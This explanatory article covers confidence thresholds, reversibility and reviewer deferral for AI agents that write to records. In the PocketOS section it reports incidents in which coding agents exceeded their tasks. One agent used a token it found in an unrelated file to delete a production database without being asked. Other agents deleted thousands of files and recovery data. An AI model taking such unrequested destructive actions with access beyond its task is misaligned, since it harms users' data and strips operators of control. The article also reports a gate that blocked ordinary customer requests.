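# How AI agents should handle uncertainty before writing to persistent records

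## How writing to a record differs from answering a question

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. Many agents can change data as well as read it, for example by updating customer files, closing support tickets or saving notes to their own long-term memory. A persistent record is stored information that outlasts the conversation and that people or programs later rely on. A write is an action that creates, changes or deletes something in such a record, while a read-only answer informs the user and changes nothing. Before each write, the agent or the software around it must decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead, and what to do if it is not.

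Suppose a company's database has two customers called J. Silva, one on Mill Road and one on Harbour Street. An employee asks a clerical agent for J. Silva's address. The search returns both customers, and the agent picks the first and gives the Mill Road address. If the employee meant the other Silva, they have a fair chance of noticing the mistake immediately, because they are looking at the answer, know why they asked, and may remember that this customer lives near the harbour. If they do notice, the agent can look again, and correcting the mistake takes one extra message.

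The next day the employee writes that J. Silva has moved to 22 Station Road and asks the agent to change the address. The agent picks the first customer again. The record for the Silva on Mill Road now shows an address where they have never lived, and the record for the Silva who moved still shows the old one. The agent reports that it has updated J. Silva's address, so the employee has no reason to object. Station Road exists and the postcode is valid, so the database raises no error. A month later a billing program prints the address on an invoice and a warehouse worker copies it onto a parcel. The address looks like every other entry in the table, and the worker has no way to know that two customers matched the name.

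This kind of mistake is a silent wrong write, which technically succeeds and raises no error but leaves the record wrong. A person sees a wrong answer before it has any effect, whereas somebody has to go looking for a wrong write. The difference is one of degree, since an employee who posts a contract to Mill Road because of a wrong answer has done something hard to undo, and a wrong write is easy to reverse once somebody notices it if the database keeps old values.

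### Where the doubt gets lost

A language model produces text. A tool call is a piece of that text in an agreed format, giving the name of a tool and its inputs, which the surrounding software executes before returning the result to the model. The full sequence of steps and tool results on one task is the trajectory. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations:

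τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T)

For the address change, a₁ is the search for "J. Silva" and o₁ is the pair of matching customers. The second action, a₂, is a call to the update tool with a customer number and the new address, and o₂ is a success message. The commit, the moment when a proposed write takes effect in the record, falls between a₂ and o₂. All the evidence of doubt is in o₁. The update call has fields for the customer number and the address but none for noting that two customers matched, so the doubt is missing from the record after the commit, though it may remain in a log.

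Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The Silva case needs a stricter test, because the database did change, and only a comparison with what the employee wanted would reveal the error. Anthropic also points out that agents change their environment as they work, so mistakes can propagate and compound. If the same agent later sends change-of-address confirmations, it will read Station Road from the Mill Road customer's file and treat it as fact.

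### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer or action is correct. It may come from the model's own statement, the probabilities it assigns to words, or a separate program. Confidence is calibrated when it matches results, so that about 90% of the answers or actions given 90% confidence are correct. An agent that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points.

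Three measures recur in the research literature, and the hundred answers give a value for each.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with fuller bands counting for more. Here there is one band, and the ECE is 0.20.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is 0.25, which is exactly what the agent would have scored by claiming 50% every time.
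- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here every score is the same, so it is 0.5, the value for pure chance; a perfect ranking scores 1.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right cases from wrong ones. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If the agent lowers its claim from 90% to 70% on all hundred answers, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.21. But an operator still can't use confidence to send only the thirty wrong answers to a human clerk, because any cut-off catches either all hundred answers or none. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will fail. They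 also warn that the evaluator's choice of confidence bands can change the ECE enough to alter which of two methods looks better.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small open model, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. That was close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

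The opposite failure is easier to handle. An agent that assigns 99% confidence to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly, so a cut-off at 97% would separate them. Finding that cut-off requires a set of past cases with known results, and it works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### Acting on some cases and holding back on others

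In selective prediction, a system acts only on cases where its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it acts on. On the rest, it either abstains (declines to answer or act) or defers (passes the decision to a person or another system). The table below shows ten hypothetical address changes in order of confidence.

| Case | Confidence | Proposed write is | No threshold | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.90 |
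|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | write | write | write |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | write | write | write |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | write | write | write |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | write | write | write |
| 5 | 0.85 | wrong | write | write | hold |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | write | write | hold |
| 7 | 0.60 | right | write | write | hold |
| 8 | 0.45 | wrong | write | hold | hold |
| 9 | 0.35 | right | write | hold | hold |
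| 10 | 0.25 | wrong | write | hold | hold |
| Coverage | | | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong writes | | | 3 of 10 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

Raising the threshold reduces both errors and coverage. At 0.90, the agent makes no wrong writes but also holds back three correct changes, which someone then has to deal with.

The method is much older than language models. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints two papers by the engineer C. K. Chow on machines that read printed characters. The first, from 1957, concerned numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, so it also dealt with turning uncertain readings into data that an office would rely on. Chow let the machine reject a character, and assigned a higher loss to a rejection than to a correct reading. A misreading had the highest loss, usually by a wide margin, because the designer worried most about undetected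 errors.

Chow worked out this trade-off in a 1970 paper. The best rule rejects a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on those losses. Rejected characters are rescanned or inspected by hand. Each further reduction in errors tends to require more rejections than the last. The table shows the same pattern. A threshold of 0.50 holds back three writes, two of them wrong, and raising it to 0.90 holds back three more, only one of them wrong.

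Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated without identifying any errors. This is useful because finding misreadings takes human inspection, whereas the machine can count its own rejects. If the probabilities are right, each accepted case contributes an expected error of one minus its confidence. For the seven writes at or above 0.50 in the table, these amounts add up to 1.04, and there is one actual error. For the four writes at 0.90 or above, they add up to 0.19, or nearly 5% per write, so the lack of errors at that threshold is partly due to the small sample. The expected totals are close to the actual ones because the invented scores are calibrated overall. Chow assumed the probabilities were known but acknowledged that designers of real systems seldom have them.

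In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the harder case of a system that has to learn from a limited set of examples. They adopted the name selective classification and split the system into two functions, one that gives an answer and another that determines whether to use it. They defined coverage as above and risk as the average loss on the accepted cases. A system can achieve zero risk by rejecting everything, so the interesting problem is whether it can guarantee zero risk and still accept some cases. Their strategy accepts a case only if every rule that fits the examples so far gives the same answer. With a finite list of candidate rules and no noise in the data, this guarantees useful coverage once there are enough examples. With an infinite set of rules, the guarantee can fail completely. For linear classifiers, they found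 a distribution of cases that forces any zero-risk system to reject everything. Customer data is not noise-free, so these results don't transfer directly to a clerical agent, but the strategy suggests a sensible habit of holding back when two customers fit the request and would lead to different writes.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts two ways of stating the goal. The cost-based model assigns penalties to rejections and errors and minimises the total. The alternative sets a maximum error rate among accepted cases and maximises coverage, the share of cases accepted. A company is using the second if it tolerates one wrong address per thousand automatic changes and wants to make as many automatic changes as that limit allows.

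A model's error rate means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, but they should be compared at equal coverage, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues also favour keeping the confidence threshold outside the model, where an operator can move it, because a model trained to abstain has a roughly fixed answer rate. For writes, such a threshold can serve as a gate, a check outside the model that allows or blocks a proposed write before the commit. One agent can then have a strict threshold for bank details and a loose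 one for delivery notes.

Lin and colleagues observe that a curve of risk against coverage ignores the harm that abstaining can do partway through an agent's trajectory, when some of the work may already be done and irreversible. If the clerical agent changes Silva's billing address but then abstains from changing the delivery address, the file is left in a state that nobody asked for.

### What has to be right

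A reading machine had one thing to get right, the identity of the character. The address change has five.

- The user's intent: "J. Silva has moved" may call for a new postal address, a new delivery address, or a change that should wait until the end of the month.
- The target record, which is where the agent went wrong with the two Silvas.
- The values: 22 Station Road and not 2 Station Road, with the matching postcode, in the correct field.
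- The current state of the record. A colleague may have entered a later address this morning, after the agent last read the file.
- Permission to make the change. The employee may have the right to view customer files but not to edit them, or company policy may require the customer's own confirmation.

If the agent is 95% sure of each of the five things a write must get right, and errors in them are independent, the whole write is right about 77% of the time. A confidence score for the write has to cover all five. The probability a model assigns to the words "22 Station Road" mainly reflects whether the values are right, and it could be close to 1 while the agent is editing the wrong customer's record.

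## Working out what a wrong write would cost

An agent that is 77% sure a write is correct may be sure enough to add a tag to a customer's file, but it shouldn't delete the file at that confidence. How sure it needs to be depends on what happens if the write is wrong. An operator can work out much of this before the agent runs, starting with a list of the agent's tools and what it would take to undo the effect of each.

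### Sorting the tools

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. The paper is about users who change their minds while an agent is working, but a mistake raises the same problem of how to get back to a desired state.

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo.
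- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. If a is the action and a⁻¹ its inverse, performing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Setting and unsetting a flag is an example.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. A traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee, and the sender of a wrong email can send a correction.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

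The name of the first class is misleading, and "read-only" would be safer. Programmers normally call an operation idempotent if running it five times has the same effect as running it once. Setting J. Silva's address to 22 Station Road fits that definition, and it is the write that went wrong.

A tool's class also depends on the circumstances in which it is used. Even if the database keeps old values, the address change is no longer exactly reversible once a colleague has entered a newer address, because restoring the old value would overwrite the newer one.

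Zhai and colleagues trace their classes to the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A database transaction normally succeeds or fails as a whole, which becomes impractical when a job takes hours or spans several systems. A saga splits the job into steps that commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the last step of a travel booking fails, the software cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, an agent system that prepares its compensating actions while planning a job and runs them in reverse order on failure. This works well for errors the system detects, but a silent wrong write reports success, so nothing triggers the compensation.

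Zhai and colleagues argue that the class of an action sets a minimum for what it takes to correct it, and that a more capable agent can't lower that minimum, since planning can't unsend an email. Their proof does little more than restate the definitions, but they also ran an experiment. Agents used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, the user contradicted something the agent had just done, and the agent went back to the earliest conflicting step and planned again from there. When every tool was read-only or reversible, a language model acting as judge gave the repaired work 3.70 out of 5, against 3.89 for an agent that knew the user's final wishes from the start. When some tools were compensable or irreversible, repaired work scored between 2.84 and 3.06, and the gap between the two agents grew to between 0.44 and 0.77.

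Operators reduce the damage from mistakes mainly by changing the tools, for example by adding an undo command or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job. Zhai and colleagues also propose calculating, before a run, the share of a task's tools that are read-only or reversible. This measure is crude, because an agent with nineteen search tools and one tool that deletes databases scores 0.95.

### Grading how much an undo recovers

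With only four classes, a refund that loses a 2% fee falls in the same class as one that loses half the money. POLAR, a gate for agents that use tools, replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person sorts the tools in advance by going down a list of questions and stopping at the first that fits.

| What the person finds | Score | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the action exactly | w | None, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number |
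| The tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Another action compensates, with a known loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the difference in price |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| The effect leaves the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

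The person's confidence in the entry is w. If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.855. When an undo takes several steps, the lowest step score is used, so a single irreversible step makes the score zero. The gate blocks any write that scores below 0.80.

The condition in the second row improves on fixed classes. A clerical agent can safely change the address on an order until the warehouse prints the label, and a gate can check the order's current status to determine whether that has happened.

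Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the shop, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the strongest models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests.

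It isn't clear that the grading helped even where scores rose. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so the exact-inverse version refused nearly every change. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures whether an action is recoverable, not whether it is harmful. In their table, passing a customer to a human scores zero, although that is often the safest choice for an agent in doubt.

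### The chance that somebody notices

An undo button helps only if somebody presses it in time. Let D be the full damage if nobody catches a wrong write, u the cost of undoing it, and p the chance that somebody notices before the damage is done. The expected cost of a wrong write is then

C = p × u + (1 − p) × D

Suppose a correct write is worth 1 unit, and a wrong delivery address loses 500 units if nobody notices it in time and 5 if somebody does and undoes it. If somebody notices in time in 90% of cases, the expected loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 54.5 units, so one wrong address cancels the value of about 54 correct ones. If somebody notices in time in 99% of cases, the expected loss falls to 9.95 units.

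Of the 54.5 units, 50 come from the one case in ten that nobody catches. Making the undo effortless would reduce the total by 4.5 units, while raising the chance of noticing from 90% to 91% would reduce it by 4.95. Operators who want to limit the harm from mistakes should therefore work on getting them noticed, perhaps by having the system notify the customer whose file has changed. If the Silva on Mill Road were notified of a change of address, they would know immediately that it was a mistake because they hadn't moved.

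| Wrong write | Class | Cost of undoing | Chance of noticing in time | Full damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Reversible | 5 | 90% | 500 | 54.5 |
| Delivery address, customer notified | Reversible | 5 | 99% | 500 | 9.95 |
| Charge to a customer's card | Compensable | 30 | 98% | 500 | 39.4 |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | Irreversible | none possible | makes no difference | 500 | 500 |

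These figures are invented, but they show why the class alone doesn't determine how much harm a wrong write does. The charge is harder to undo than the unannounced address change, but it does less harm on average because people notice it on their card statements.

The hardest of the three numbers to estimate is p, because a log of corrections contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Suppose customers and staff report 90 wrong addresses in a year, all in time. The operator then checks one write in ten at random and finds 3 errors that nobody had reported, which suggests about 30 across the year. The chance of noticing is then roughly 90 in 120, or 75%, and the expected cost is about 129. Three errors are thin evidence, but this estimate is better than assuming that every mistake gets reported.

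### What makes the damage larger

One call can change many records. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to step in halfway. The error rate per call is also a poor measure of damage, because one call may change a single address and the next a whole table.

An error gets harder to undo over time as other programs copy it. The undo cost of 5 applies only if the wrong address is in one place. Once it has reached the invoice and the parcel, somebody has to find and correct each copy, including those on paper.

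The formula assumes that an undo works whenever someone tries it, but the same mistake can also destroy the means of recovery. In the case of the 48,000 files, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent also deleted data that could have helped to reverse the changes. If b is the chance that the backup survives, and that chance doesn't depend on whether anyone notices the mistake, p × b replaces p. With a 99% chance of noticing and a 90% chance of a usable backup, the expected cost is about 59 rather than 9.95.

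Operators are also likely to leave out harm to people outside the conversation. If a hospital's agent sends J. Silva's appointment letter to the wrong house, the missed appointment may do Silva a great deal of harm and the hospital very little. Silva has no say in the agent's decision and may not know that an agent was involved. The figure for full damage should include Silva's loss even though it will never appear in the operator's accounts.

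### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live production database, which those companies relied on. The date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases.

No single account of the PocketOS deletion covers everything. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. Railway hosted the database, and in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains more about how Railway's deletions and backups worked. Both writers had a company to defend. *'Rogue' AI agent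 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) is the best news account because it includes the recovery, although it wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

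Abdelwahab confirms the main technical facts: the agent found the token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab adds that whether a deletion could be reversed depended on how it was made. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately, with no undo.

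The two sides disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and that the most recent usable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Some newer clients were still paying through Stripe, a payment processor, but had no account in the restored database. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate copies at another site. The recovery supports Railway's position that the data survived. On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back, and Leib reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. But even though Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes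 of the deletion, the rental companies still went through Saturday without their records.

The agent's reason for deleting the volume is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. This reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weaker evidence than the command itself, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which by then included the outcome. The two companies' accounts establish that the job was in staging, the deletion hit production and the token gave access to both. Neither account includes the agent's reasoning from before the command. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may not have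 considered the question. Either way, it misjudged the scope of the action, and checking which environment the volume belonged to would have caught the mistake.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a later model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case, in which the same model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Spectacular failures are more likely to make the news, so these reports can't show how often agents make this mistake, only that more than one model has made it.

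### Fixing the costs before the agent runs

An agent that is wrong about what a write will affect will also be wrong about how much harm it could do. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it should delete a volume. A correct deletion would gain 1 unit, and the agent believes a wrong one would lose only 5 because the volume is a test copy. The expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.5, so going ahead looks sensible. If the volume actually holds production data worth 500 units, the expected loss is 50. Asking the agent to weigh the consequences more carefully doesn't help much, because it would repeat the calculation with the same false belief about the volume.

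Operators should therefore classify writes by how much harm a mistake would do, in advance and outside the model, and use those classes to set how sure the agent has to be. Each class should take into account the tool, the target and the route together, since deleting a staging volume through a dashboard with a 48-hour delay carries a different risk from deleting a production volume through an API with no delay. If the gate can't identify the target, it should default to the one where a mistake would do the most harm.

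Credentials can enforce part of this. A token that works only in staging would have failed on the production volume whatever the agent believed. Crane complained that Railway offered no such limits, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so running the same command by mistake would now do much less harm. The delay is long enough for a missing database, which people notice within minutes, but it would run out long before anyone noticed J. Silva's wrong address.

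Classes set in advance can be wrong too. Kang and colleagues warn that their gate may approve an action if the person sorting the tools overlooks an irreversible effect. Crane didn't know everything the token allowed, and would probably have classed it as harmless. But an operator has time to test such beliefs before an agent acts on them, by restoring a backup and trying the token on a volume nobody needs.

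## Setting the confidence needed before writing

Once an operator has an expected cost for each class of wrong write, a short calculation gives the confidence an agent needs before making one. Let B be the benefit of a correct write and C the expected cost of a wrong one, both compared with leaving the record alone, which counts as 0. If the write is correct with probability p, its expected value is

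p × B − (1 − p) × C

The agent should write only if this is at least 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) ≥ C, so the rule is

p ≥ C / (B + C)

The table applies it to the losses worked out earlier, with B set to 1, and adds a casual answer for comparison, where a mistake does about as much harm as a correct answer does good.

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Confidence needed | Expected value at 95% confidence |
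|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer | 1 | 0.500 | +0.90 |
| Delivery address, customer notified | 9.95 | 0.909 | +0.45 |
| Delivery address | 54.5 | 0.982 | −1.78 |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | 500 | 0.998 | −24.05 |

An agent that is 95% sure which J. Silva the employee means should give the address when asked for it, but shouldn't change it unless the system will notify the customer. The agent is equally sure in both cases, but a wrong change made without notice does more harm than a wrong answer. A single threshold for everything an agent does will therefore be too strict for answers or too loose for writes. This assumes that p is the true probability, but a model's stated confidence may differ from it.

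Only the ratio of C to B matters, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). An operator can therefore count in dollars, minutes of staff time or multiples of the value of a correct write. Elkan also notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

Doctors have a version of the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Writing C for H turns this into C/(B + C). The paper also multiplies the harm by a weight that reflects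 the patient's own values. If the patient whose letter went to the wrong house would mind twice as much as the hospital assumes, C should double.

Research on language models uses the rule to score answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts with a chosen threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold requires deducting 9 points for each wrong answer.

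### Asking a reviewer

An agent in doubt can also ask someone. Suppose asking costs a, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay, and the reviewer always makes the correct write. Asking is then worth B − a. Writing without asking is at least as good when

p × B − (1 − p) × C ≥ B − a

which simplifies to

p ≥ 1 − a / (B + C)

If the agent can ask for reliable help at a penalty of 0.1, the confidence it needs to change an address with notification rises from 0.909 to 0.991. The option to ask raises the threshold whenever this penalty is smaller than the value of a correct write, because asking is then better than dropping a doubtful case.

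This is Chow's rule for reading machines in a different notation. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for a choice between two labels, where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c:

- choose "positive" if P(positive) > 1 − c;
- choose "negative" if P(positive) < c;
- otherwise reject.

For a write, c is a/(B + C). If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A gate's confidence scores therefore need to be accurate near its threshold, but errors elsewhere don't affect the decision unless they move a case across the threshold.

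*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for language models as one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. The paper measures error cost relative to the correct outcome, so it corresponds to B + C here. Using C alone would set the threshold for a casual answer at 0.90 instead of 0.95, but would make a negligible difference for a deletion. The paper also proves that a constant bias in confidence raises the expected cost by shifting the threshold. If an agent is overconfident by two percentage points, a threshold of 0.991 lets through writes that are only 97.1% likely to be correct.

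Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability q, and the reviewer's mistakes cost as much as the agent's, asking is worth q × B − (1 − q) × C − a. Writing without asking is at least as good when

p ≥ q − a / (B + C)

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small model that must either answer a question or hand it to a larger model. An agent can usually also leave a record alone, so a write must pass the basic threshold, C/(B + C), too. Asking must also be better than leaving the record alone, which requires q to be at least (C + a)/(B + C).

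Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it should delete the only copy of a file. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time is available at a cost of 0.1. The three options are worth:

- deleting the file: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01
- deferring to the reviewer: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 500 − 0.1 = −9.12
- leaving the file alone: 0

The agent is more likely to be right than the reviewer, so it has no reason to defer. But its confidence is well below the 99.8% that a deletion requires, so it should leave the file alone. Asking the reviewer would be worthwhile only if the reviewer were right more than 99.8% of the time.

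| Action | No reviewer | Reliable reviewer | Reviewer right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Delivery address, customer notified | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| Delivery address | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.982; asking doesn't pay |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.998; asking doesn't pay |

Lowering the cost of review would hardly help with the deletion. *Pyramid MoA* (2026), which studies handing questions from weaker to stronger models, divides the reasons not to ask into a cost barrier and an imperfection barrier. For the deletion, the cost barrier is 0.1/501, or about 0.0002. The imperfection barrier is the reviewer's 2% error rate, which is about a hundred times larger.

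These calculations treat the reviewer as a replacement for the agent, who decides the case afresh. Many reviewers do something different: they see a proposed write and approve or reject it. Suppose the reviewer approves 98% of correct deletions and rejects 98% of wrong ones. A wrong deletion now needs a mistake by both, and the deletion is worth

0.99 × 0.98 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 500 − 0.1 = +0.77

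So a reviewer can be well worth having as a second check even if they weren't worth asking for a fresh decision. But the benefit disappears if they catch fewer than about 83% of the agent's wrong deletions, as would happen with a tired clerk who approves everything.

When a reviewer can only approve or reject, the agent also needs a minimum confidence before asking. If the reviewer is reliable, asking is worth p × B − a, so the agent shouldn't ask unless p is at least a/B. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an early assistant, LookOut, with two such thresholds. LookOut read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar with a draft appointment when it was high.

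The value of q should also fit the individual case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best rule for passing a case to a second model compares the two models' chances of being right on that case. A clerk who is right 98% of the time overall may do no better than the agent when two files match "J. Silva" and the request gives no other details, but the employee who wrote the request would probably know immediately which file is meant.

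### When doing nothing has a cost

Leaving a record alone isn't always harmless. If J. Silva has moved and a parcel goes out tonight, doing nothing sends it to the old address. Let M be the loss from leaving the record wrong, beyond anything already counted in B. Only a correct write prevents this loss, so M adds to the benefit of being right, and the rule becomes

p ≥ C / (B + M + C)

With C at 54.5 and M at 20, the threshold falls from 0.982 to 0.722.

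Sometimes even a wrong write avoids a penalty for not writing. For example, a support contract might impose a penalty if a ticket has no assigned team after an hour, and assigning any team avoids it. If the penalty is I, doing nothing is worth −I, and the threshold becomes (C − I)/(B + C). With C at 54.5 and I at 20, the threshold is 0.622. If I is larger than C, the agent should assign a team however unsure it is, which suggests that the contract needs changing.

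A modest penalty for doing nothing can reverse a decision. In the deletion example, a penalty of 5 would make deleting the file the best of the three options, since −4.01 is better than −5. An operator who sees a result like this should look for another option, such as moving the file to an archive.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for agents that act on stored memories. The gate assigns a loss to abstaining and lets the agent act only if the expected loss from acting is no higher. It also limits the probability of a large loss, because the expected loss can be acceptable even when there is a small chance of disaster.

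A missed benefit is easy to count inconsistently. Elkan criticises a widely used set of loan data whose cost table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. The 1 is profit the bank failed to make, but the table doesn't credit that profit when the bank does make it. A bank that gets one of each of the four outcomes ends up 4 units poorer, and a bank with four good loans ends up 4 units richer. The difference is 8 units, but the table gives 6. This mistake doesn't change the decisions, because under both ways of counting the bank should lend when the probability of repayment is above 5/6. It does make the totals wrong, which matters to an operator who wants to report how much an agent has saved.

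The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also changes from hour to hour. Horvitz notes that a rushed user loses more when the assistant fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. He also notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. For the delivery address, M is 20 on the evening the parcel leaves and might be close to 0 a week before.

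### A test on IT support tickets

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested thresholds of this kind on 47,837 support tickets from a public dataset, each in one of eight categories such as hardware, access or purchases. A program reads each ticket and either sends it to a team or leaves it for a person to sort. Choosing the team is a small write to the ticket's record, and a mistake does relatively little harm because a team that receives the wrong ticket is likely to notice.

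Gupta set the cost of a correct automatic choice at 0, sorting by a person at 1 and a wrong automatic choice at 5. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real service desk. With them, the break-even probability is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

The study used 33,486 tickets to train four conventional classifiers and another 4,784 to choose thresholds. It then tested each threshold once on the remaining 9,567 tickets. Choosing and testing thresholds on the same tickets would have overstated the savings. The table shows the test results for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs the words in each ticket.

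| Threshold | Tickets sent automatically | Correct among those | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 (chosen) | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The chosen threshold cut the cost by 38.1%, and the share of all tickets sent to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. With the other three classifiers, the cost fell by between 35.5% and 37.3%.

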